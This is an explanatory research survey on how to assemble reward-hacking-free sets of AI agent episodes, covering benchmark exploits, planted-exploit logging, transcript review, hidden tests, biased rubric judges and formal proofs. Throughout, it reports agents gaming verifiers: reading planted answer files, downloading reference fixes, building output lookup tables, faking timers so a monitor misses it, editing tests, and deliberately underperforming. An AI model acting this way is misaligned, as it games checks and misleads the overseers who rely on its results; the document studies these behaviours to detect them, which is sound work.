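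Benchmarks can still contain exploits after extensive repairs. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 repaired or retired 480 of its 731 original tasks before release. Sonnet 5.5 then attacked 100 of the remaining tasks, once without access to the tests and once with access, and found exploits in 23. The same kind of attack on Terminal-Bench 4.1 found exploits in only two of 62 tasks, both only after the attacker had read the verifier.

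A verifier can also be too lenient in ways that attackers don't look for. On a benchmark of scientific tasks, an agent that tried several kinds of attack scored zero on all 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then corrupted reference outputs, for instance by rescaling numbers or deleting values, and five of the 40 verifiers tested accepted some of them. An agent that made one of the accepted errors honestly would earn full reward for a wrong answer without any gaming.

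### What one training run uncovered

During reinforcement learning, the attacker is the model being trained, and it improves as training goes on. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of agents across 147 environments. They audited the environments before training but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run, although some of these were for crashes or broken tasks unrelated to gaming.

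They examined 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days. They searched for suspicious commands, such as attempts to read the verifier's files, and for many sessions ending on exactly the same score, which often means a constant answer is earning reward. They also reconstructed the work behind the three best sessions in each environment and checked what it actually did.

The most common fault, found in 60 environments, was revealing part of the reference answer to the agent, most often in the feedback on its work. In 16 others, an answer that took little or no work could earn much of the score. In one task, building a WebAssembly interpreter, printing an error for every input earned 75% of the best honest score. Putting the verifier in a separate container doesn't prevent this, since the agent hasn't tampered with anything.

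When one exploit was removed, agents often found another. In one environment, the agents could find the reference fix in the code repository's history, so Zarov and colleagues removed that history. In a later audit, 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the fix from the internet instead. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others, so they collected about 87% of all the reward. If someone had assumed the environment was clean after the first repair and used its best-rewarded episodes as anchors, most of those episodes would have been gaming.

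In another environment, agents had to write a compiler. The verifier also graded them on altered copies of the public test programs to catch memorised outputs. One agent built a table of outputs that ignored the kinds of changes the verifier made. It matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. Zarov and colleagues consider freshly generated test programs the complete fix, because an agent cannot look up outputs for programs that did not exist when it built the table.

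An anchor's record should therefore also include the version of the environment that produced it. When an audit finds a new exploit, researchers can recheck old anchors using logs stored outside the agent's container, where the agent can't edit them.

### Planting an exploit and logging its use

A designer can add an exploit on purpose and record which agents use it, instead of trying to remove every exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) places a layer of software between the agent and an ordinary environment. The layer adds the exploit, such as a file that contains the answer, and monitors every action the agent takes.

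Each planted exploit has a function *h*(*o*, *a*) that equals 1 if taking action *a* after observation *o* uses the exploit, and 0 otherwise. An episode is flagged if *h* equals 1 at any step. This doesn't require a judge model or any interpretation of the agent's reasoning.

They applied this to text-based games such as Wordle and Sudoku. All 13 single-player games had a hidden solution file, and five of them also had a planted bug in the rules that the agent could find by reading the source code. In two-player games, a file revealed the opponent's instructions.

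In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), Roth, Bercovich and Efroni extended the idea to 89 command-line tasks. They added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests, with a note explaining what the files were for. Software logged any access to these files. With the ordinary task prompt, GPT-5.6-Sol opened at least one of the files in 34.5% of episodes. A general warning against unintended solutions reduced this to 15.9%, and an explicit ban on reading the folder reduced it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened files more often after the general warning, in 59.8% of episodes compared with 47.7% before, and still did so in 16.3% under the explicit ban.

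An empty log shows only that the agent did not use the planted exploit. If the agent exploits some other weakness in the task, the log stays empty and the episode looks clean. Roth and colleagues therefore describe the method as "sound but not complete" and treat their rates as lower bounds. They built on a revised release of Terminal Bench, which they say contains fewer unknown exploits.

An empty log does not show that an agent would avoid harder exploits, even if the agent ignored an answer file in plain sight. In the games, GPT-5.4-mini never opened a hidden solution file, but it used a planted bug in 40% of the trials that offered one. GPT-5.4 also left the solution files alone and used the bugs in 28% of trials.

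Roth, Bercovich and Efroni tested four models on additional benchmarks. Of the four, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but gamed ImpossibleBench tasks least often. ImpossibleBench's tests contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by gaming them. All four models gamed at least 78% of ImpossibleBench tasks and at most 2% of the tasks in a third benchmark, EvilGenie.

A flag is also weaker evidence of gaming than it looks. Roth, Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. In one command-line episode, Opus 5 read and used the planted tests, then told the user so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them.

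Flagged episodes don't belong in an anchor set, but they can serve as labelled examples of gaming by the model under study, which a clean set lacks. The detection rate measured on them applies only to the kinds of exploit they contain. A detector might recognise an agent opening a forbidden file but miss a subtler trick in its code.

### Honest rewards, dishonest attempts

Removing exploits changes the reward for gaming, but it doesn't directly stop an agent from attempting it. A model that learned to game in other environments may still try in one where gaming no longer works.

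Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, saw this on 20 programming tasks that take agents hours. They had tested the tasks against adversarial agents and added several layers of protection. A judge model then reviewed 1,300 episodes and found actions that looked like exploit attempts in 13.8% of them. In 132 episodes (10.2%), the agent submitted work containing a deliberate bypass of the verifier, but none of these episodes earned any reward.

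GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its episodes, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5%. The true rates may be higher, because the review could find only exploits that left traces in the transcript or set off one of the verifier's alarms.

All 1,300 episodes would count as clean, as far as the review could tell, if clean means that no exploit succeeded, but at least 13.8% would not if it means that the agent never attempted one. Keeping only rewarded episodes removes the 132 known bypasses, but not necessarily the other 47 or so episodes with suspicious actions, since an agent can try an exploit, give up and then solve the task properly.

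For example, suppose an agent attempts an exploit in 100 of 1,000 episodes and works honestly in the other 900. Suppose also that a failed exploit receives no reward and that the agent's success rates match those of Opus 5 in the hardened Terminal Bench environments, which were 12.1% for attacks without hints and 91.2% for honest work.

| | Full reward | No reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 821 | 79 |
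| Exploit attempts | 12 | 88 |

After hardening, about 1.4% of the rewarded episodes are gaming. In the original environments, with success rates of 69.9% and 93.1%, the figure would be 7.7%. It would rise back to 7.1% if the agent learned to beat the hardened verifier as often as an attacker with the source code does.

Among the unrewarded episodes, 53% contain an exploit attempt. In the original environments the share would be about 33%, because some of the exploits that fail after hardening would have been rewarded. A good anchor set needs honest failures as well as successes. In a hardened environment, honest failures and failed exploits both go unrewarded, so someone has to look at what the agent did to tell them apart.

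## Transcripts checked by people

People usually check what an agent did by reading its transcript, which records what the agent wrote, the commands it ran and what they returned. But readers miss things, and transcripts don't record everything.

### How a review works

In *BenchShield*, the person who contributed an agent's run first proposed labeling it as gaming, not gaming or needs review. Three annotators then checked every record independently under the same written rules, and the team resolved their disagreements. For each exploit, they marked where the agent explored, prepared, first tried the exploit and first succeeded. The finished collection has 456 runs, 314 of which contain gaming.

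Besides the transcript, the annotators had the verifier's source code, which showed which actions could affect the score, and the outcome record, which showed whether an action had done so. They also had the task's configuration, which showed what the agent could reach.

A reviewer has to read the whole run, because in the gaming runs the median first attempt at gaming came 60% of the way through, after the agent had done some legitimate work. Reading only the final code can also miss gaming. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and on one of these tasks its model judges agreed on 41 cases of gaming. In all 41, the evidence was in the course of the run, not directly in the code.

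The simplest rule for an anchor set is to drop any episode on which reviewers disagree. This wouldn't work for a benchmark, where every run needs a verdict and somebody has to settle each dispute. The drawback, as with confused agents, is losing some odd-looking honest episodes that a detector might flag.

### A benign label and a missing flag

An episode may be labeled "benign" because someone read it and found nothing wrong, or only because nothing prompted anyone to read it. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) mostly used the second kind of label in *EvilGenie*. They gave coding agents 154 programming problems with tests that were easy to cheat. In their most thorough scheme, a person reviewed a solution if any of five model judges flagged it, if it failed hidden tests after passing the visible ones, or if the agent had edited the test files. They reviewed 27 cases, spot-checked some of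 the others and assumed the rest were clean.

Having a person review every alarm shows how often the automatic checks raise false alarms, but not how much gaming they miss, so Gabor and colleagues treat their gaming rates as lower bounds. The unflagged solutions would be poor clean examples for calibrating a similar detector, which would probably miss the same exploits.

### What MALT contains

The evaluation group METR distinguishes the two meanings in MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), which it released in October 2025. MALT has 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks.

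| Group | Transcripts | Read by a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed benign | 1,014 | Yes |
| Unprompted, with a labelled behaviour | 171 | Yes |
| Prompted to show a behaviour | 1,505 | Yes |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 | No |

Contractors and METR employees reviewed the first three groups, 2,690 transcripts in all. METR reports no figure for how often the reviewers agreed.

The labels cover attempts as well as successes, and they include behaviors other than gaming. METR counts 103 unprompted examples of what it calls generalized reward hacking, in which a model tried to bypass a task's constraints or ignored its instructions. In one, a model told to make a training script run faster linked to the original model instead of training a new one. Other labels mark runs in which the model gave up early, hard-coded a solution or reasoned about being tested. The prompted transcripts all come from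 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR instructed to underperform in various ways. METR also tried prompting models to game their tasks, but this didn't work well, so all the gaming in MALT is spontaneous.

METR found the gaming by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and running an automated classifier. A person then reviewed each gaming run before METR included it. The first two searches could easily have missed an exploit that produced an ordinary score in a run that used none of the keywords.

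The effect of this selection is extreme for OpenAI's o3. People reviewed 56 of its transcripts in MALT, and 55 of them carry a label for gaming or hard-coding. The searches picked out runs that looked suspicious, so this proportion doesn't show how often o3 misbehaves. METR says that the label frequencies are not a meaningful measure of how often models behave this way, because only some tasks can produce anomalous scores and the runs to review were not chosen at random.

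The confirmed-benign transcripts are also unevenly spread across models. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 988 of the 1,014, and o3 produced one. Anyone who needed more clean o3 episodes would have to use its 293 presumed-benign ones.

### Where the 6% error rate comes from

METR expects about 6% of the presumed-benign labels to be wrong, or roughly 490 transcripts. It says only that this estimate is based on the reviewed set. The estimate can't be the share of all reviewed, unprompted transcripts that carry a label, because the searches inflated that share to 14%.

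The published counts seem a likelier source. People reviewed all but four of the collection's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 transcripts, and 65 of the 1,053 they reviewed (6.2%) carry a label. METR may have assumed that unread transcripts contain something worth labeling at the same rate.

If so, the 6% is a rough guide at best. The rate comes from two Claude models, while the pool comes almost entirely from other models, including o1-preview, DeepSeek-V3 and older versions of Claude. METR's searches had presumably removed some of the gaming from that pool, which would make the true rate lower. Any gaming that the reviewers of the Claude transcripts missed would make it higher.

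The 6% also counts behaviours that a gaming detector is not meant to catch. Only 27 of the 65 labelled Claude transcripts have a reward-hacking label, or 35 if hard-coded solutions count too. At those rates, about 210 to 270 of the presumed-benign transcripts would contain gaming, rather than 490. If a threshold is set to flag 5% of the anchors, 6% contamination could account for every flagged anchor, but 3% could not.

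### TRACE and synthetic transcripts

Naturally occurring reward gaming is hard to collect, so Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian had a model write examples for *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026). Their dataset, TRACE, has 517 synthetic coding conversations, of which 249 are benign and the rest cover 54 kinds of exploit.

Claude Opus 4.5, running in the coding tool Claude Code, received a description of one kind of exploit, with instructions to search the web for real incidents and write a realistic conversation in which the exploit emerges gradually. For the benign conversations, the model started from the same categories but had to show the task done honestly, in a way that takes some thought to recognise. Automatic checks for realism and detectability then selected candidates for human review.

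Three software engineers independently judged whether each candidate conversation contained an exploit, what type it was, how realistic the conversation was and how hard the answer was to find. About 81% of the candidates passed the review, and Deshpande and colleagues removed those on which the engineers strongly disagreed. The average difficulty was 2.5 on a five-point scale, where 2 means a few minutes of reading and 3 means about 15 minutes.

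The engineers' agreement on whether an exploit was present had a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, and on its type 0.82. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of items on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each assigned labels at random, in their usual proportions. The correction matters for anchor sets because most candidates are clean. Two reviewers who each call 90% of episodes clean without reading them will agree 82% of the time, and their kappa will be zero. In a set divided about evenly between gaming and benign, like TRACE, a kappa of 0.78 means agreement on roughly 89% of items.

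Synthetic transcripts have the advantage that their labels start from what the writer was told to produce, not from a search for suspicious runs. But Claude wrote each TRACE conversation in full, including the user's messages and the command output, with no actual verifier or reward involved. A benign TRACE conversation is therefore a model's idea of honest work, and it can't show how an agent in training behaves when it works honestly. METR's natural transcripts don't have this problem, although METR says its spontaneous examples are few and not very diverse.

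### How much reviewers miss

Reviewers can mostly agree and still be wrong, because they can all overlook the same exploit. Measuring how often they miss exploits requires episodes whose true labels are known in advance. The closest experiments concern honest mistakes rather than gaming.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent on short Python tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the available tests didn't catch. Participants could read the code, run it and question the agent, and they knew that the tests covered only basic functionality. They still failed to resolve the defect in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor reason to accept an episode as clean.

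Skill and time made more difference. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though each group had only a few people. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others.

Attention also seemed to fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small but worrying for anyone building an anchor set, because its reviewers read one clean episode after another. Mixing known gaming episodes into the queue might keep reviewers alert and would also show how many they miss.

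Review is worthwhile even when reviewers miss many gaming episodes. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 candidate episodes are gaming, and that a reviewer misses half of these but never rejects a clean one. The reviewer approves 970 episodes, of which 30 are gaming, so the share of gaming episodes falls from 6% to 3.1%. A second reviewer with the same miss rate would reduce it to 1.6%, but only if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a subtle exploit is hard for everyone to see.

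Judgements about behaviour can be less consistent than those in TRACE. For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), crowd workers read conversations between AI agents and answered yes-or-no questions about persuasion, deception and similar conduct. On 53 transcripts with two readers each, the pairs gave the same answer 68% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.27. The TRACE reviewers were experienced engineers with a detailed list of exploits, which may explain much of the gap.

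Reviewers also agree less when they have to make finer distinctions. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), three model reviewers agreed well on whether to flag a submission, with kappas of 0.76 and 0.82 in two settings. Kappa fell to between 0.60 and 0.63 when they also had to separate honest work from uncertain cases and hacks from attempts. These reviewers were models, but people who apply the no-attempt standard have to make the same distinctions.

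All of this is indirect evidence about gaming. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes experimental work on human oversight as mostly controlled studies of artificial tasks, and nothing in this section contradicts that.

### Help from a model

A model can summarise a long transcript or point to suspicious steps, but the reader may repeat its mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a review aid on 12 people who judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. The aid listed each task's requirements, marked whether the agent had met them and linked each mark to the evidence. The researchers prepared the marks from the agent's own reasoning, so if that reasoning wrongly treated a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a green tick.

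Accuracy barely changed, from 73% without the aid to 77% with it. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers in both conditions, so the aid did not help them catch any more errors. It did reduce the time they took to catch one, by about 40 seconds on average. It also raised their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

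One of METR's examples shows how the same thing could happen with gaming. An agent that had to speed up a program altered the clock so that the scoring script measured a thousandth of the actual time. A monitor based on o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had made valid improvements without manipulating any timers. A hurried reviewer who read that explanation might never look for the altered clock.

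An audit can also look better than it is if the annotator and the original labeler make the same mistakes. For example, a language model produced most of the HACKTRACE labels, and the annotator who audited them had a language model's help. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* used a blinded annotator to check how model judges classified the reasoning behind confirmed hacks. The annotator judged the reasoning deceptive in 24.0% of a random sample of 150 hacks, while GPT-5.5 judged it deceptive in 35.4% of all 491. The two agreed on 87.3% of the sample.

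A model can sensibly be used to add episodes to the pile that people read closely, but never to approve one as clean. The person should record a verdict before seeing the model's. People also need to decide the flagged cases themselves, because discarding every episode that a model flags would remove the false alarms that the anchors are used to count.

### What the transcript leaves out

In MALT, all but two of the confirmed-benign transcripts include the model's written reasoning, but only 22% of the presumed-benign ones do. The missing reasoning may not matter much for detecting gaming. METR's monitors detected reward hacking about as well when the reasoning was hidden from them, although METR had only a few suitable runs to test. METR's explanation is that an attempted exploit has to appear somewhere in the agent's code or other output. Deliberate underperformance may not leave such evidence.

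Effects that the log doesn't record are a bigger problem. In one *BenchShield* case, an agent had to write a program that makes a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. Its program rewrote the robot's description file to make the robot almost weightless, so that nearly any movement would pass the physics checks. The transcript shows the agent writing the program, but the file would change only when the verifier later ran that program. A reviewer would have to read the submitted code to spot the exploit, because the transcript shows no forbidden actions.

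Conversely, in roughly a fifth of the exploits in that collection, the agent tried to use something in its workspace that the verifier ignored. The annotators could settle these cases only because the reward records and the verifier's output were still available.

*BenchShield* tested how much the extra records matter by giving a model only the task, the transcript and the final result for 40 runs. The model classified 36% of them correctly, missing 65% of the gaming runs and flagging 62.5% of the others. This is worse than random guessing, so missing information can't fully explain the errors, and people might do better with the same material. Still, it is easy to store the verifier's code, its output and the agent's final files with each transcript, and a later reviewer can't recover them once they are gone.

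## Outcomes checked by a stronger independent measurement

If a transcript doesn't provide enough information, a reviewer can measure the agent's finished work again with a check that didn't influence the reward. This check is stronger than the training verifier if it rejects wrong work that the verifier accepts. It is independent if the two don't tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 rewarded episodes are wrong, and a second check passes all the correct ones but misses 10% of the wrong ones. It passes 820 episodes, of which 20 (2.4%) are wrong. If the two checks tend to miss the same errors, the second might miss 60% of the wrong episodes instead. It then passes 920 episodes, of which 120 (13%) are wrong.

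In general, let *w* be the share of rewarded episodes that are wrong, *m* the share of those that the second check misses, and *r* the share of correct work that it rejects. The wrong share of what it passes is

*wm* / (*wm* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)).

Rejecting correct work therefore reduces both the number of anchors and their purity. With *m* at 10% and *r* at 50%, the figure in the example doubles from 2.4% to 4.8%.

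Measuring *m* on all wrong solutions can understate it, because only those the verifier accepts could become anchors. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 wrong solutions and the verifier accepts 100 of them. If a second check misses 60 of those 100 and 40 of the other 900, its miss rate is 10% overall but 60% on the accepted solutions.

Even a perfect outcome check shows only that the outcome is correct. In *EvilGenie*, Gemini edited the test script to remove its time limit, then submitted a correct solution. This episode would pass any test of the solution, but a reader of the transcript would reject it. Outcome checks also can't supply examples of honest failures, where the model got the task wrong without cheating. They work best alongside transcript review, which can reveal tampering but may miss wrong answers that a test would catch.

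### Hidden tests

The simplest second check is a set of tests that the agent never sees. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues held out a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to 10, without telling the agents.

Across three coding agents, 14 solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Human reviewers classified seven as gaming. Another three used a heuristic, a method that gives the right answer on many inputs without solving the problem in general. The other four were honest attempts that each failed just one hidden test, three because they were too slow and one because it missed an edge case.

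Wrong solutions that pass the hidden tests are a bigger problem for an anchor set. The published percentages imply that 70 of Claude Code's solutions passed the visible tests on the 145 problems without known faults in their tests. Seven of the 70 were hard-coded or heuristic, and the hidden tests rejected four of those seven. The hidden tests reduced the share of such solutions among passing solutions only from 10% to 4.7%.

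The three that got through were heuristics, and Gabor and colleagues blame poorly chosen test cases in the source benchmark. The visible and hidden tests came from the same collection, so they had the same gaps. Splitting a test suite at random gives tests that the agent hasn't seen, but not independent ones. Tests from a different author or generator would be less likely to share those gaps.

A model judge that read only the problem and the final code did better than the hidden tests. On the 145 problems, GPT-5 caught all 12 confirmed cases of gaming and raised one false alarm, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four cases. But 12 cases is a small sample, and the reviewers had looked mostly at solutions that some automatic check had already flagged.

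GPT-5 missed two cases on a problem with a faulty test. The agents had matched the test's wrong answer, which may have looked like an ordinary mistake to a judge that couldn't see the tests.

### Comparison with a reference solution

If a reference solution exists, a checker can run it and the agent's solution on the same inputs and compare the results. These can include inputs that no existing test covers.

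Rajan applied this method to the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. Its developers had fine-tuned it on 5,016 episodes, selected because their patches passed the tests. Rajan extracted 3,973 of the patches and found that 280 had the same text as the reference. From the rest, Rajan took one patch per task in 12 code repositories and got usable results for 873.

For each task, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked the ones the bug report described. The script was run twice on the reference solution so that inputs with unstable results could be discarded. Opus 5.5 then judged whether each difference on a described input meant the fix was wrong.

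| Finding | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on a case the bug report describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged to be a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

Opus 5.5 judged 91 of the 169 patches in the middle row harmless, because they differed from the reference solution in something like ordering or formatting. It judged another 18 unclear. A patch can therefore differ from the reference and still be acceptable, and in 15 of the harmless cases the agent's patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference did.

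The 6.9% rate of wrong fixes depends on the reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which didn't see the earlier verdicts, confirmed 56 of the 60 wrong fixes and added 32 more. The rate is 6.4% if both models must judge a patch wrong and 10.5% if either judgment is enough. No person reviewed any of these patches. In another public training set, R2E-Gym, 16.7% of patches differed on a described case, and Opus 5.5 judged 5.4% to be wrong fixes.

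Some of the wrong fixes were plainly gaming. One patch detected the random seeds the tests used and looked up the answers in a table. Others may have been honest but incomplete attempts, such as a patch that loaded only 400 of 589 lexers (programs that split source code into tokens).

Someone choosing anchors from this data could drop all 169 patches that differ on a described case. That would remove the 60 known wrong fixes but also 91 harmless patches, and leave 704. Requiring the same result on every tested input would leave only 343. The stricter rule also favours solutions that resemble the reference, so it samples honest work poorly when a task has many valid solutions. Under either rule, a wrong patch can survive if the script doesn't try the input on which it fails.

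### Tests aimed at a particular solution

Comparison with a reference can penalise an agent for choices that the task left open. Writing new tests from the task description avoids this, but a new test may itself expect the wrong answer. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, combined the two approaches so that each covers the other's weakness:

1. A model breaks the task description into requirements that it can test.
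2. It reads the agent's solution, looks for requirements that the solution may violate, and writes tests for them.
3. It runs each test on the reference solution and keeps only the tests that the reference passes.
4. It runs the remaining tests on the agent's solution.
5. If the solution fails a test, a reviewing model decides whether the task description really requires the behaviour in question.

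An audit of 4,487 solutions that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks rejected 1,545 (34.4%). The share rejected ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, though the SWE-Marathon figure comes from only 28 solutions.

This is not a gaming rate, because some rejected solutions seem to be ordinary mistakes. In one rejected solution, an agent that had to make a compressed file smaller than an earlier version cut data off the end of a valid file. The result passed a test that checked only the length, but no program could decompress it. Another agent wrote list-handling code that failed when a program assigned a list to a reversed slice of itself, which looks like an oversight. Neither episode has a correct outcome, so neither should be an anchor under that standard.

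The figures also depend heavily on what counts as wrong. Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the passing solutions on DeepSWE, a benchmark whose tests were written specifically to be strong. Rajan probed 1,344 passing solutions from the DeepSWE leaderboard and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong.

The two results were much closer before the last steps of that review, because 542 of Rajan's 1,344 solutions (40%) differed from the reference on a stated requirement. Two model reviewers both called 47 of them wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12 (0.9% of all solutions), which Rajan treats as a lower bound. The audits also used different models and solutions as well as different rules. People building an anchor set can leave out all 542 solutions without deciding which ones deserve credit, as they would have to for a benchmark.

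But rejecting solutions freely doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are all correct. Yao and colleagues also tested a cheaper method, which replays the tests written for one solution on all the other solutions to the same task. On three benchmarks it caught 72.4% of the solutions that the full audit rejected, at 15.4% of the cost. It also rejected 947 solutions that the full audit had accepted. If the full audit is right, filtering with the cheaper method lowers the share of wrong solutions only from 43% to 33%. Some of the 947 may be faulty, but Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vague task descriptions.

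Even the full audit depends on the reference solution meeting every requirement of the task. If the reference misses one, it fails valid tests for that requirement, and the audit discards those tests. GPT-5.5 ran the audits and also wrote some of the audited solutions, so it may have overlooked the same requirement in both roles.

Step 3 would have removed 65 of the 105 model-written tests (61.9%) in Rajan's repair experiment, described earlier. Some of the faulty tests had ordinary bugs, such as a wrong import path, and one asserted the opposite of the function's documented behavior.

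A test that accepts the reference can still miss a known exploit. In the runs that filtered out tests that reject the reference, a model judge said many of the remaining tests blocked a known exploit. Running the tests could confirm or refute 42 of these verdicts, and 16 were wrong because the exploit passed the test. A new test should therefore accept the reference and reject at least one solution known to be wrong.

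### A clean reward tracked beside a biased one

No reference program can check essays or medical advice, so the verifier is often a language model that grades answers against a rubric (a list of criteria). Agents can learn to exploit that model's biases.

To study this, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL with a deliberately flawed reward. One judge grades an answer against the rubric. Another looks for a planted feature, such as praise of the answer within the answer itself, and adds a bonus:

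*J*<sub>biased</sub> = *J*<sub>clean</sub> + 0.5*b*,

where *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. Training uses the biased reward, and the researchers record the clean score separately.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each of four planted biases on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations. They suspect that in the other two, the rewarded feature was too rare for the model to discover in the time available.

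They dated the start of gaming to the step when the gap between the biased and clean rewards and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature had both passed their thresholds. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common starting step. That step ranged from 68, for blessing phrases in health answers, to 478, for self-praise in the instruction tasks.

Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without it raised the score to 47.4.

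Tracking a second reward like this can show only how the two rewards differ. Here the difference is 0.5*b, so the average gap is half the share of answers with the planted feature. Any fault in the clean judge appears in both rewards and cancels out. If that judge scores long answers higher, for example, the model can learn to pad its answers without changing the gap. Wang and colleagues therefore call the clean score an "operational reference" for quality. Both of their judges use the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, so shared faults are quite likely.

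Their own benchmark results may include an example of shared faults. The model trained on instruction tasks with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of instruction following, while the model trained without the bonus scored 33.3. But the model trained with the bonus scored higher on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers (10.5 compared with 8.5). Wang and colleagues suggest that habits learned from gaming may happen to suit the Arena-Hard judge's preferences. If so, anyone using Arena-Hard as the stronger check would have preferred the model that had learned to game.

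CHERRL can show that an answer lacks the planted feature, but not that the answer is clean. It is mainly useful for testing methods of choosing anchors, because the researchers know which answers earned the bonus and can count how many gaming answers each method lets in.

### Expert judgement of the finished work

An expert can recognise a valid but unanticipated solution that a fixed test would often reject. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points to the company's GDPval benchmark, for which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade each piece of work as a whole. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive.

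The same article shows how much automatic tests can get wrong, even after experts have screened them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected from 1,699 after three software engineers had independently reviewed each one. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these tasks, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138.

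In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task didn't specify. One test file imported a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the task, so a correct solution with a different function name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug in a function that finds modular roots, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

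OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation after finding flaws in roughly 30% of that benchmark's tasks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

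Overly strict tests reject good episodes, and they can also make the remaining anchors unrepresentative, because an agent may pass such a test by already knowing the answer. One task's tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the software it was fixing. This isn't gaming in any obvious sense, but anchors chosen with this test would consist largely of solutions from memory or lucky guesses, with little ordinary problem-solving.

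The engineers in these audits examined tasks and tests, but judging an agent's solution directly may be no easier. In the study of planted defects described earlier, people who could read and run the code still failed to resolve most of them. Expert judgement is most useful where it differs in kind from the automatic check, such as in deciding whether an unexpected result breaks a requirement or just differs from the reference.

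### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every possible input to a program, or every input up to some size, whereas tests try only a limited number. Somebody writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step.

A proof checker is an attractive way to check work by an untrusted agent because it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that a model can hallucinate freely while writing a proof because the checker will reject anything invalid. Checkers have bugs, but programmers have written versions of the checker for Lean, a popular proof language, in several programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a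 bug in one version is unlikely to be in another, so running several provides independence that a random split of tests lacks.

A badly configured checker can still let an agent cheat. In one of the two exploits that Rajan found in Terminal-Bench 4.1, the verifier accepted a Lean proof that used a custom command to turn off the checker's central test.

Such proofs used to take a lot of work. Experts spent 20 person-years writing 200,000 lines of proof for the 8,700 lines of C code in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler.

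In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, which describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that each of 239 test programs built on these libraries exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. The guarantee holds within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

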